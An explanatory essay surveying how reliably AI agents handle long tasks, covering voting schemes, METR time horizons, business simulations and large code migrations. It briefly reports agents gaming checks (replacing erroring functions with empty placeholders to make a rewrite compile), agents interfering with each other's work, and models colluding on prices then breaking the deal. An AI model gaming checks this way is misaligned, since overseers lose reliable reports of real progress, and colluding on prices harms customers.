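The assumption that mistakes are never corrected is the easiest to dispute. A reasoning model can write a wrong number in its working, then correct it and still reach the right answer. Suppose a model makes a mistake on 1% of steps but fixes 90% of those mistakes before they affect anything else. Its effective error rate is 0.1%, so it has a 50% chance of completing 693 steps successfully, instead of 69.

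In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) built a system that corrects mistakes by voting and tested it on the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. With one error per thousand moves and no correction, the chance of getting every move right would be less than 1 in 10⁴⁵⁵.

The system, called MAKER, handles each move in the same way:

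1. It asks a language model for one move. The prompt contains the strategy, the current position of the discs and the previous move. The model has to return the next move and the position that results.
2. It discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format.
3. It repeats the request until one answer has three more votes than any other.
4. It puts the winning position into the prompt for the next move.

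To see why this works, suppose that there are only two candidate answers and that the model gives the right one with probability p. If the winner needs a lead of k votes, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the vote picks the wrong answer about once in a billion moves, and a run of a million moves has a 99.9% chance of containing no errors. With k = 2, that chance is only about 35%.

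MAKER got every move right using GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model without reasoning training. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini made fewer mistakes per move but would have cost much more for the whole run. Cognizant (2025), whose AI lab led the work, reports that small models without reasoning training gave the most reliability for the money.

The lead the winner needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total cost of an n-step task grows in proportion to n × ln(n). A task a thousand times longer costs somewhat more than a thousand times as much.

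This favourable cost depends on splitting the task into single moves. If each request covered m moves, a vote would be correct only if the model got all m right, which has probability pᵐ. As m grows, correct votes become rare and the expected cost rises exponentially. This may be why Sinha and colleagues gained so little from majority voting on answers that covered many steps. Splitting alone isn't enough either, since Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked it for a few Hanoi moves at a time without a vote.

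Voting also requires mistakes to differ from one attempt to the next. If more than half of a model's attempts at a step give the same wrong answer, more votes make that answer more likely to win. Even in this very uniform puzzle, a few positions caused far more errors than the rest, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues found that the filter in step 2 helped mainly with these positions. The error rate rose to around 10% for answers longer than about 700 tokens, apparently because the model's reasoning had become muddled and repetitive.

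The Tower of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. People already know the strategy and can put it in every prompt. A few lines of text describe everything that matters about the current position, so the model doesn't need a record of earlier moves. Each step also has one right answer, so a program can count matching votes. By contrast, an agent redesigning a company's software must first work out what the steps are, and two good engineers might take different ones. Meyerson and colleagues say that how widely their method applies depends on whether important problems can be split this way. They had promising early results with a version that broke up large multiplications on its own, but multiplication also has a single right answer.

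MAKER's million-move run shows that a language model's small error rate doesn't have to make the combined system fail when the model runs inside a voting program, and people who use language models for long tasks can put them inside such a program. A defender of LeCun could reasonably reply that the reliability comes from the voting program and that the model is as fallible as ever, but this defends only his claim about a single stream of tokens.

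### Different kinds of error

The formula uses a single error rate for every kind of error, so an arithmetic slip and a misunderstood instruction count equally. But a vote would probably fix the slip and could easily confirm the misunderstanding. How best to prevent errors therefore depends partly on which kinds matter most on long tasks.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, studied this with HORIZON, a set of tasks that they could lengthen in controlled ways. The tasks involved websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated pair of robot arms. The team measured a task's length as the fewest actions needed to complete it, so an agent's unnecessary actions didn't add to the length. They lengthened tasks either by inserting steps that no agent could skip, such as making a file read-only and checking this before making it writable, or by combining several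 tasks into one.

GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet failed in 1,995 of 3,132 runs. Success rates tended to hold up for a while as tasks grew longer, then drop sharply. On the robot tasks, they fell almost immediately. The GPT agent succeeded in 92.6% of the shortest robot tasks, but in 40.7%, 25.9% and 7.4% as the tasks grew longer. If the longer tasks were just independent repeats of the short ones, the agent would still complete four in a row about 74% of the time, so combining them evidently added difficulty. In one failed run, for example, an agent tried to pick up a second cube with a gripper that was still holding the first.

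A language model then read each failed run and assigned it a main cause from seven categories:

- **Environment:** something changes or goes wrong in the surroundings and the agent doesn't notice, as when a command fails and it carries on regardless.
- **Instruction:** the request is unclear, or the agent misses part of it.
- **Planning error:** the agent breaks the task down badly or chooses the wrong action.
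- **False assumption:** the agent treats a guess as a fact.
- **Catastrophic forgetting:** the agent stops obeying an earlier instruction that is still in its context window.
- **Memory limitation:** the agent loses information that no longer fits in the window, or that a summary left out.
- **History error accumulation:** an early mistake persists and distorts later steps.

Planning errors were the most common cause of failure in every domain, from 36.7% of failures on operating systems to 94.9% with the robot arms. History error accumulation, the category closest to LeCun's account, caused 0.1% of operating-system failures and none elsewhere. The project page for *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* gives the judge's instructions, which are to name one primary cause and the step where the failure first occurred. A judge following them would tend to record the original mistake and leave out its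 consequences, so the low figures don't show that mistakes rarely spread.

The team checked the judge against a person on 40 failed runs and found strong agreement, with a kappa of 0.84. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and 1 is perfect. Two human experts agreed less with each other, at 0.61, which suggests that the categories overlap somewhat.

Wang, Bai and colleagues report that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer, which would mean that long tasks fail for different reasons from short ones. However, they publish breakdowns by domain and by model, not by length. These show that planning errors were common overall, but they may have been just as dominant among the shorter tasks. About two-thirds of the runs were operating-system tasks, so the totals mostly reflect that domain.

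The researchers infer that larger base models alone are unlikely to solve the problem, and that agents need better methods for planning, memory and checking their work. One of their reasons is that the gap between the two models narrowed on the longest tasks in three of the domains, but the simple formula also predicts this. On a task of 500 steps, a model with 99% step accuracy succeeds less than 1% of the time and a model with 98% almost never does, so the two look equally bad even though the first can complete tasks twice as long.

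Comparing two models from different companies also can't show the effect of making a model larger. It isn't entirely clear which models these were, since one of the paper's captions lists the older GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Memory limitation caused 18.3% of the GPT agent's failures and 2.2% of Claude's, which suggests that the base model matters quite a lot. Sinha and colleagues did compare sizes within a family and found that larger models carried out more steps, although size alone didn't eliminate self-conditioning.

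The claim that better methods help has stronger support than the claim about scale. *LongHorizon-Harness*, released in August 2026, reports that a scaffold designed for long tasks raised Claude Opus 4.7 from 20.0% to 34.3% on part of OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. The model was the same in both cases, so the improvement came from the scaffold. The comparison doesn't show how much higher a stronger model would have scored in the original scaffold. Testing the claim about scale would require running several sizes of one model family in the same scaffold and counting each type of failure at each task length.

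## Measuring ability by the length of tasks

Counting steps works well for puzzles, but two engineers who fix the same fault may take different steps. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures a task by how long a skilled person takes to finish it. Debugging a program and training a small neural network have few steps in common, but each might take a person two hours.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

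METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure:

1. Professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity attempt each task while METR times them. A task typically gets about four attempts, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Its length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes after one hour and four hours give a length of two hours.
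2. An agent attempts each task six times. A program scores the attempts, and reviewers check any that look like cheating.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to predict the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% time horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

If p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, the curve is

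ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

The number α reflects the agent's overall ability, and β reflects how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. At 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). At 80% the left side is ln 4, or about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is the 50% horizon multiplied by 2^(−1.39/β).

METR first estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80% success, as tdo (2025) quotes in *tdko's Shortform*. These figures imply a β of about 0.56, so each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by about 1.8. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

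### What the hours refer to

A time horizon measures task length by how long people take, not how long an agent runs. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and look things up less. Running for three days therefore doesn't show that an agent has a three-day time horizon.

Success rates also vary between tasks of similar length, so a model with a two-hour horizon doesn't have a 50% chance on every two-hour task. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

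The people METR timed were skilled but new to each task, so a "two-hour task" is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. An employee who already knew the code might need much less time. The task must also be a single piece of work. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as a thousand one-hour tasks, since a thousand people could do them at once.

Nearly all the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields but very different horizons, and it expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. In a discussion on Transformer, an AI news site, one critic objected that many of the horizons from other fields rest on guesses about how long the tasks take people, so their agreement with METR's trend supports it less than it seems to.

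### From minutes to a working week

In March 2025, METR reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It revised its tasks in January 2026 with *Time Horizon 1.1* and has since added newer models.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
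| o3 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The revision raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It also changed the estimates for models already measured. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Because the estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the trend became steeper, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

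METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the other 26. Cost is a large part of the problem. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two experts attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours, which could easily cost over a million dollars.

By early 2026, the suite had too few hard tasks to measure the best models precisely. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that it had 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours, and that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. With so few failures on long tasks, it was hard to estimate the task length at which the model's success rate would fall to half, which is why its interval was so wide. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements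 above 16 hours were unreliable.

On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to The Information's account of the results, cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, horizons grow about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the seven-month pace. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models still fell short of people on the update's tasks that need judgment.

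A working week is well within the range METR gave for Opus 4.6 in February, so the newer figure alone doesn't show how much agents improved in between. The longer tasks were needed to tell a 12-hour horizon from a 40-hour one.

Cotra, who works at METR, doubts that the scale remains meaningful for projects lasting several weeks. Splitting an hour of debugging among several people would be very hard, because each action depends on the one before. A month-long project is easier to split, and may go better with a written design and separate assignments. If most long projects are bundles of shorter ones, agents that reliably finish 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of almost any size. Cotra suspects this won't fully work, because people on a large project still benefit from an understanding of the whole that a list of assignments can't capture.

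### Does success have a half-life?

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that an agent's chance of success might decay with task length in the way a radioactive substance decays with time. Suppose that each minute of human work carries the same risk of an error that ruins the task. The chance of success on a task of length t is then

p = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the half-life, which equals the 50% time horizon. This is LeCun's formula with minutes of human work in place of steps. It fixes every other horizon as well. Setting p to 0.8 gives

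t = h × log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 0.32 × h

so an agent should reach 80% success on tasks about a third as long as its 50% horizon. The 99% horizon should be only one sixty-ninth as long.

METR's early figures don't fit a constant risk of failure well. With a constant risk, GPT-5's 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but METR estimated 25. o3's 50% horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of 30 minutes, but METR estimated 20. Both models were less reliable on short tasks than a constant risk implies.

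This comparison is weaker than it looks, because METR did not estimate the 80% horizon separately. The logistic curve has only two adjustable numbers, so results at one end affect the fit at the other. METR (2026) notes that an agent's 80% horizon can fall because the agent got better at hard tasks.

Repeated attempts at the same task provide a better test. With a half-life of 2 hours 17 minutes, GPT-5 would have a 63% chance of success on a 90-minute task and a 40% chance on a 3-hour one. Six independent attempts would all succeed or all fail on no more than about 7% of tasks in that range, but GPT-5's attempts did so on about two-thirds of them. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. A standard logistic fit with independent attempts predicted that about 60% of the sets of attempts would have a single outcome, but 83% did.

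Success therefore depends much more on which task the agent gets than on chance during the task. This can also explain the short 80% horizons. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of all tasks and 8 hours on the other half. Its average success rate is then 80% at 20 minutes and 50% at about 90 minutes. The ratio of these horizons is 0.22, instead of the 0.32 expected from a single half-life, even though each task follows Ord's formula exactly.

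The formula may still summarize averages adequately. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both exponential decay and METR's logistic curve to models' results on a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. The two fits produced similar model rankings and similar horizons. But someone deciding whether to run an agent again needs to know about the individual task. If failures were due to chance, a second attempt at a task near the horizon would succeed about half the time, but another attempt at any of the one-third of tasks that GPT-5 failed every time would probably fail too.

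### How much the estimates depend on the analysis

METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and fitted a spline, a flexible curve, to METR's data on 228 tasks. They found that difficulty hardly changes among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes. A rise in an agent's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold and look the same on METR's chart.

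Nguyen and Fithian's method predicted success on tasks it had not seen better than the straight-line version did, and most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The method matters less for the newest models, whose horizons are far above the flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that another flat or steep stretch could appear among longer tasks, so a sudden jump in the horizon might reflect the tasks rather than the models.

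The human times are uncertain too. METR had no valid measurement for 29% of the 228 tasks and used an expert's value instead. Even where it had measurements, it left failed attempts out of the average and treated the result as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for these problems and found that:

- including the uncertainty in human times made the horizons' confidence intervals 14% wider;
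- taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%;
- a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction;
- the doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

The doubling time is more stable because halving every human time would halve every horizon without changing how fast the horizons double. Errors in the human times would distort the trend only if they grew or shrank with task length. ErnestScribbler suggests this could have happened if METR assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, and the public data can't rule that out.

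METR's corrections also affect the longest time horizons most. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in METR's fitting procedure. Fixing it cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed older models' horizons less. For a model near the limit of what the task suite can measure, an estimate of "about 12 hours" means little more than that its horizon is longer than Opus 4.5's.

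Some critics think the method understates progress. People also fail more often on longer tasks, but METR holds agents to the same 50% success rate at every length. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that comparing agents with the human success rate at each length would show faster progress towards human level. The idea is reasonable, but it needs good records of how often people fail at long tasks, and METR has timed people on very few long tasks.

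### When passing the tests isn't enough

METR chose tasks with clear instructions and results that a program can score. Real work is usually messier. METR rated its tasks on 16 kinds of messiness for the March 2025 paper, and agents did worse on the messier tasks. METR later found that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when it is scored automatically.

SWE-bench gives agents real problems to fix in open-source projects and runs tests on the result. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that people who maintain such projects rejected half of the changes that had passed. They objected to poor code quality and violations of project conventions, which the tests didn't measure.

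A high benchmark score doesn't guarantee work that an employer would accept either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which top Epoch's index of benchmark results.

### What happens inside the companies

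OpenAI has published the success rates of agents that its own researchers use. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This description covers the longest tasks the system can do but gives little information about how often it succeeds. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. The Rundown AI noted that the success charts also left out tasks with an uncertain outcome.

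The follow-up in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated how often agents finished a task without help. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the rates in the first two rows below. The last two rows are rough horizons from drawing a METR-style curve through the two rates, using 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths.

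| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

These figures are another problem for the half-life model. If the risk of failure were constant, doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success, so a 46% success rate would fall to 21%, but the agents succeeded 35% of the time. Researchers may have been more selective about which long tasks they gave the agents, which would also make the success rate fall more slowly.

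METR's rough figure for GPT-6 Astra is a 40-hour working week, about 18 times the implied 50% horizon for October. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar comparison at 80% success and adds figures from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon. He calculates that METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as the real horizon at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. For the best models of 1 September, the ratios rise to 133 and 177. He puts those models' METR-style horizon at 26.7 hours, which implies real horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

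Naam estimated the long horizons in these ratios from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. METR didn't measure them. The ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer because they compare each company's data with an estimate for the same model. The larger ratios compare one company's everyday results with the best model available from anyone.

Even with a perfect conversion, the two kinds of horizon would measure different things. METR's hours are the time taken by outsiders who are new to the task, while OpenAI's are the time a researcher would need. If an outsider needs three times as long as an employee, a two-hour task at OpenAI is a six-hour task on METR's scale. Success also means something different, since an agent can pass METR's automatic checks with work that a colleague would send back.

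The biggest difference is in the tasks. METR removes tasks that turn out to be confusing or have faulty scoring. Nobody does this for a researcher's requests, some of which may be unclear or impossible. Suppose that 15% of requests can't be fulfilled, however short they are. To reach 80% overall, the agent must then succeed on 94% of the rest. For an agent whose success declines with length as GPT-5's did, these requests would cut the 80% horizon to less than a fifth of its former length, but the 50% horizon only to almost two-thirds. A small share of bad requests could therefore account for much of Naam's ratios without the agent being any less able.

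Naam is right that a horizon from METR's suite greatly overstates the length of task that a company can give an agent and expect it to finish. Employers have to deal with unclear requests, so the company data are the better guide to what they can delegate. Those data don't show that METR's chart is wrong about the tasks it covers, and METR itself says that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can do eight hours of a professional's daily work.

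Naam also uses OpenAI's 80% horizon between June and October to argue that real horizons are growing far more slowly than METR's trend. This conclusion depends heavily on the choice of 80%. In the rough calculation above, the 80% horizon barely changed between March and October, while the 50% horizon grew about 2.6-fold, doubling every five months. That is slower than doubling every 3.6 months but faster than the seven months METR first reported. Both results are extrapolations from two success rates, and OpenAI's mix of tasks changed over the period, so some of the growth may come from researchers learning what to delegate.

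## Holding to a goal through a long undertaking

Most tasks behind METR's time horizons end when the agent hands in its work. A business or a large software project goes on for months, and the results of a decision often arrive much later. To do well, an agent needs coherence, which means keeping its goals, commitments and lessons consistent over hundreds or thousands of actions. If it finds out in March that a supplier cheats, it must still avoid that supplier in August.

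To stay coherent, an agent has to change its plan when it learns something important and otherwise stick to it. This is different from finding a plan in Blocksworld, which never has to change because nothing happens that the solver didn't know about at the start. It's also different from executing a plan, as in the running-total test by Sinha and colleagues. They gave models the complete list of steps, but nobody can write such a list for a year of running a shop.

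### Running a vending machine

Researchers often study coherence with simulated businesses, which fit months of trading into a few hours. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave nine models $500 and a simulated vending machine with a daily fee of $2. The agent emailed wholesalers to order goods, set prices, and told a helper agent to do physical jobs such as restocking. A formula calculated each day's sales from prices, weather, day of the week and product variety.

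Each of these jobs is easy, but a run could last 2,000 messages, and the agent saw only the last 30,000 tokens of its history. It could save anything else in notes of unlimited size. The score was the agent's final net worth, made up of its cash, the money in the machine, and its unsold stock at wholesale prices. Each model had five runs, and one person did the task once for comparison.

| | Average net worth | Worst run | Share of the run before sales stopped |
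|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 80% |
| One person | $844 | (single run) | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 44% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 50% |

Results varied widely between runs of the same model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet increased its net worth in only three of its five runs, so those three must have averaged at least $3,360. o3-mini made money in four of its five runs, but much less of it. The person was still selling when the run ended after 67 simulated days. Backlund and Petersson think people would vary much less than the models did, although a single run can't show this.

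In its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tracked its stock and daily sales, and worked out that it sold more at weekends. In its shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, it told the helper to stock goods that hadn't arrived yet. It also acted as if the simulation would end after ten days without sales, when it would actually end after ten days of unpaid fees. It looked for a support team that didn't exist and announced that it was closing the business. When the simulation kept charging the $2 fee, it tried to contact the FBI. Agents rarely recovered from spirals like this.

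Backlund and Petersson found no clear correlation between breakdowns and the point at which the agent's small context window filled up, and they infer that memory limits weren't the cause. Their result counts against the idea that agents work well until they start losing old text. It doesn't rule out forgetting, because once the window is full, an agent could lose a crucial fact at any later point. In the FBI run, though, the agent was sending emergency emails by its 193rd message, so the trouble probably began with a misreading.

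Andon Labs, the company behind the test, has since made a harder version, Vending-Bench 2. According to Epoch AI, agents now run the business for a simulated year and face suppliers who try to exploit them. The score is again an average over five runs. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, turned $500 into just over $8,000 and that Gemini 3 Pro finished with just under $5,500.

Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy would make roughly $63,000, about eight times what Opus 4.6 made. Much of that shortfall may be unrelated to coherence, since an agent can pursue the same goal all year and still negotiate badly. The final balance doesn't show how much each cause contributed. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending benchmark, likewise notes that final outcomes reveal little about why agents succeed or fail, so it also measures how well agents run individual sites.

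Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (August 2026) reported that the newer Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 in a test. This isn't comparable with Opus 4.6's $8,000, because Opus 5 was competing with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 on the same street. The three models could email each other, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon sold below it. It broke a commitment, but may have done so deliberately to win customers, so this isn't good evidence of incoherence.

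### Project Vend

Anthropic and Andon Labs also had Claude run a small, real shop in an experiment called Project Vend. In the first phase, according to IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026), Claude could research suppliers, answer customers, set prices and manage stock. It still failed to make a profit because its mistakes added up and customers could exploit its discounts.

The original Vending-Bench simulated sales with a formula, so no customer could ask the agent for a discount. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven real machines whose customers could message the agents with requests and custom orders. The agents made every business decision, while people did physical work such as restocking for a fee. An agent in this position has to stick to its pricing policy while customers try to persuade it not to.

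Business improved in the second phase, but by then the team had introduced a newer model, revised instructions, extra tools and new roles all at once. IntuitionLabs points out that nobody can tell how much each change contributed, so the improvement isn't clear evidence that the model itself had become more coherent.

### YC-Bench

In Vending-Bench, an agent that sets a price too high sees sales fall the next day. He, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *YC-Bench*, wanted a test in which bad decisions take longer to show. They gave agents a simulated start-up with $200,000 and eight employees to run for a year. The agent accepts contracts from six clients, assigns staff to them, and pays wages every month. Several rules make early choices matter later:

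- Completing a client's contracts builds trust, which reduces the work in that client's future contracts by up to half. It also slightly lowers trust with every other client.
- Each completed contract raises the pay of everyone who worked on it, so the wage bill keeps growing.
- About a third of clients are adversarial. Once the agent accepts one of their contracts, the work grows at least threefold and the deadline becomes nearly impossible to meet. A missed deadline costs 35% of the advertised reward.

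Adversarial clients offer good money, so the agent can't spot them by price and has to learn from its own failures. It sees only its last 20 turns and a scratchpad of its own notes, which appears in every prompt. He et al. call the scratchpad the only way to keep information for longer. But the agent can also look up each client's record of successes and failures with a single command, so it could find out which clients to avoid even without notes.

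The team ran 12 models three times each in early 2026. These seven show the range of results:

| Model | Average final funds | Bankruptcies in 3 runs | Scratchpad entries per 100 turns | Contracts open at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $1.27 million | 0 | 5.6 | 2.0 |
| GLM-5 | $1.21 million | 0 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | over $1 million | 0 | 10.6 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $394,000 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
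| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $103,000 | 2 | 4.6 | 7.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $14,000 to $103,000 | 2 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | $14,000 | 2 | 0.4 | 1.5 |

Only the top three models consistently finished with more than $200,000. Two others made money on average, though one, Kimi-K2.5, went bankrupt in one of its three runs. GLM-5 nearly matched Opus 4.6 and cost an average of about $8 a run, compared with $86 for Opus.

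Gemini 3.1 Pro can find a valid plan hundreds of steps long when it knows all the rules, and it outperformed a prize-winning classical planner in tests by Corrêa and colleagues. Yet it went bankrupt in two of three runs of a business where it had to learn some of the rules. It wrote almost nothing in its scratchpad and hardly ever inspected a contract before accepting it. Three runs are very few, however, and the two teams may have used different settings.

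Half of the models accepted adversarial contracts more often than chance. The top three did so about a quarter as often as the next best model. When the work grew after they accepted a contract, they typically detected this and wrote themselves a rule to avoid that client. He and colleagues attribute 47% of bankruptcies to adversarial clients.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed mostly because it accepted too many contracts at once. An employee assigned to several contracts splits their time between them. Suppose the whole staff could finish any one contract in four working days, and each is due seven working days after the agent accepts it. An agent that accepts them one at a time meets every deadline, but an agent that accepts four together and divides the staff evenly takes 16 working days to finish them, so all four are late.

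On the seventh turn of one run, Sonnet 4.6 wrote a correct formula for checking whether the staff could meet a deadline, along with a rule to take one contract at a time. On the next turn it accepted four contracts without inspecting any, and at one point it had 16 open. He et al. call this a gap between reasoning and execution. It resembles the failures that HORIZON's judge labelled catastrophic forgetting, in which an agent disregards an instruction that is still in its context.

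The prompt, however, told agents to run several contracts concurrently when possible, and to start a second one before moving the clock forward. Sonnet 4.6 had both this instruction and its own contradictory rule in its context on every turn, so it may have been following the prompt too literally rather than forgetting its own conclusion. Opus 4.6 had the same prompt and averaged two open contracts, so the instruction didn't force models to take 16, but a rerun without that line would test coherence more fairly.

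Grok 4.20 also kept accurate notes, recording that money was running out and naming a client to avoid. But with six days of funds left, it accepted a contract from another client, for whom it had never successfully completed one. Even Opus 4.6, in a run that ended with $750,000, accepted a contract in August from a client on its own blacklist.

All of these models date from spring 2026 or earlier. METR's estimate of the longest time horizon has since risen from about 12 hours to about a working week, so the strongest current agents would probably score higher on YC-Bench. The failures are still worth checking for, since an agent can become much better at finishing a week-long software task without becoming better at following the rules it sets for itself.

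### Rewriting large programs

In the same year, agents completed software projects that would have taken people far longer than a week. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using an early version of Claude Fable 5 to move Bun, a program he created for running and testing JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Moving all 535,496 lines took 11 days in May. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. The computing would have cost around $165,000 at list prices. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

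Sumner planned and divided the 11-day project rather than leaving one agent to pursue the goal alone. He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Agents tried the guide on three files before starting on all 1,448. Then about 64 agents worked in parallel. For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied their corrections. The reviewers saw only the change and were told to assume it was wrong.

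The compiler, which turns source code into a program a computer can run, listed about 16,000 errors in the translated code. The agents divided these up and worked through them, then did the same with failing tests. Two days after the first full test run, the number of test files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new version once every test passed on all six platforms.

The tests made this possible, and YC-Bench has no equivalent. Bun's developers had written them in TypeScript, so they worked equally well whatever language Bun itself was written in. An agent could learn from a failing test within minutes that something was wrong and roughly where. The list of failures also served as the project's memory, so an agent could pick up an item without knowing anything about the previous week.

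The old program settled most of the remaining decisions. Sumner wanted a version that matched the original closely, so agents didn't have to decide what Bun should do or how to organise it. Cotra suspected that splitting up large projects wouldn't fully work, because people benefit from understanding the whole. In Bun's case, the existing code supplied much of that understanding.

The tests didn't cover everything, and the rewrite introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. Most came from lines that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. For example, one line checked a value and updated a list at the same time. The Zig version always ran, but release builds left out the Rust version, so the list wasn't updated. The Rust rewrite was still good enough for wide use. Anthropic has shipped it in its coding tool Claude Code since June, and the programmer Willison (2026) found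 signs of it in his own copy.

Sumner also corrected the agents when they lost sight of the goal. When he asked them to get everything to compile, they began replacing functions that had errors with empty placeholders. This satisfied the request but defeated its purpose. He told the reviewers to reject such workarounds, and the problem stopped within hours. Earlier, some agents had run commands that interfered with the others' work, and he had Claude forbid those commands. He spent most of the 11 days monitoring output and adjusting instructions.

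GitHub's rebuild of the software that runs its Copilot agents was slower and more gradual. It produced 800,000 lines of Rust (Toub, *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, 2026). The work took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests, which are batches of changes submitted for review (InfoQ, *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite*, 2026). Toub estimated that it took $120,000 in computing and about three weeks of his own time, for work that would once have taken a team a year or two (Engineer's Codex, *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, 2026).

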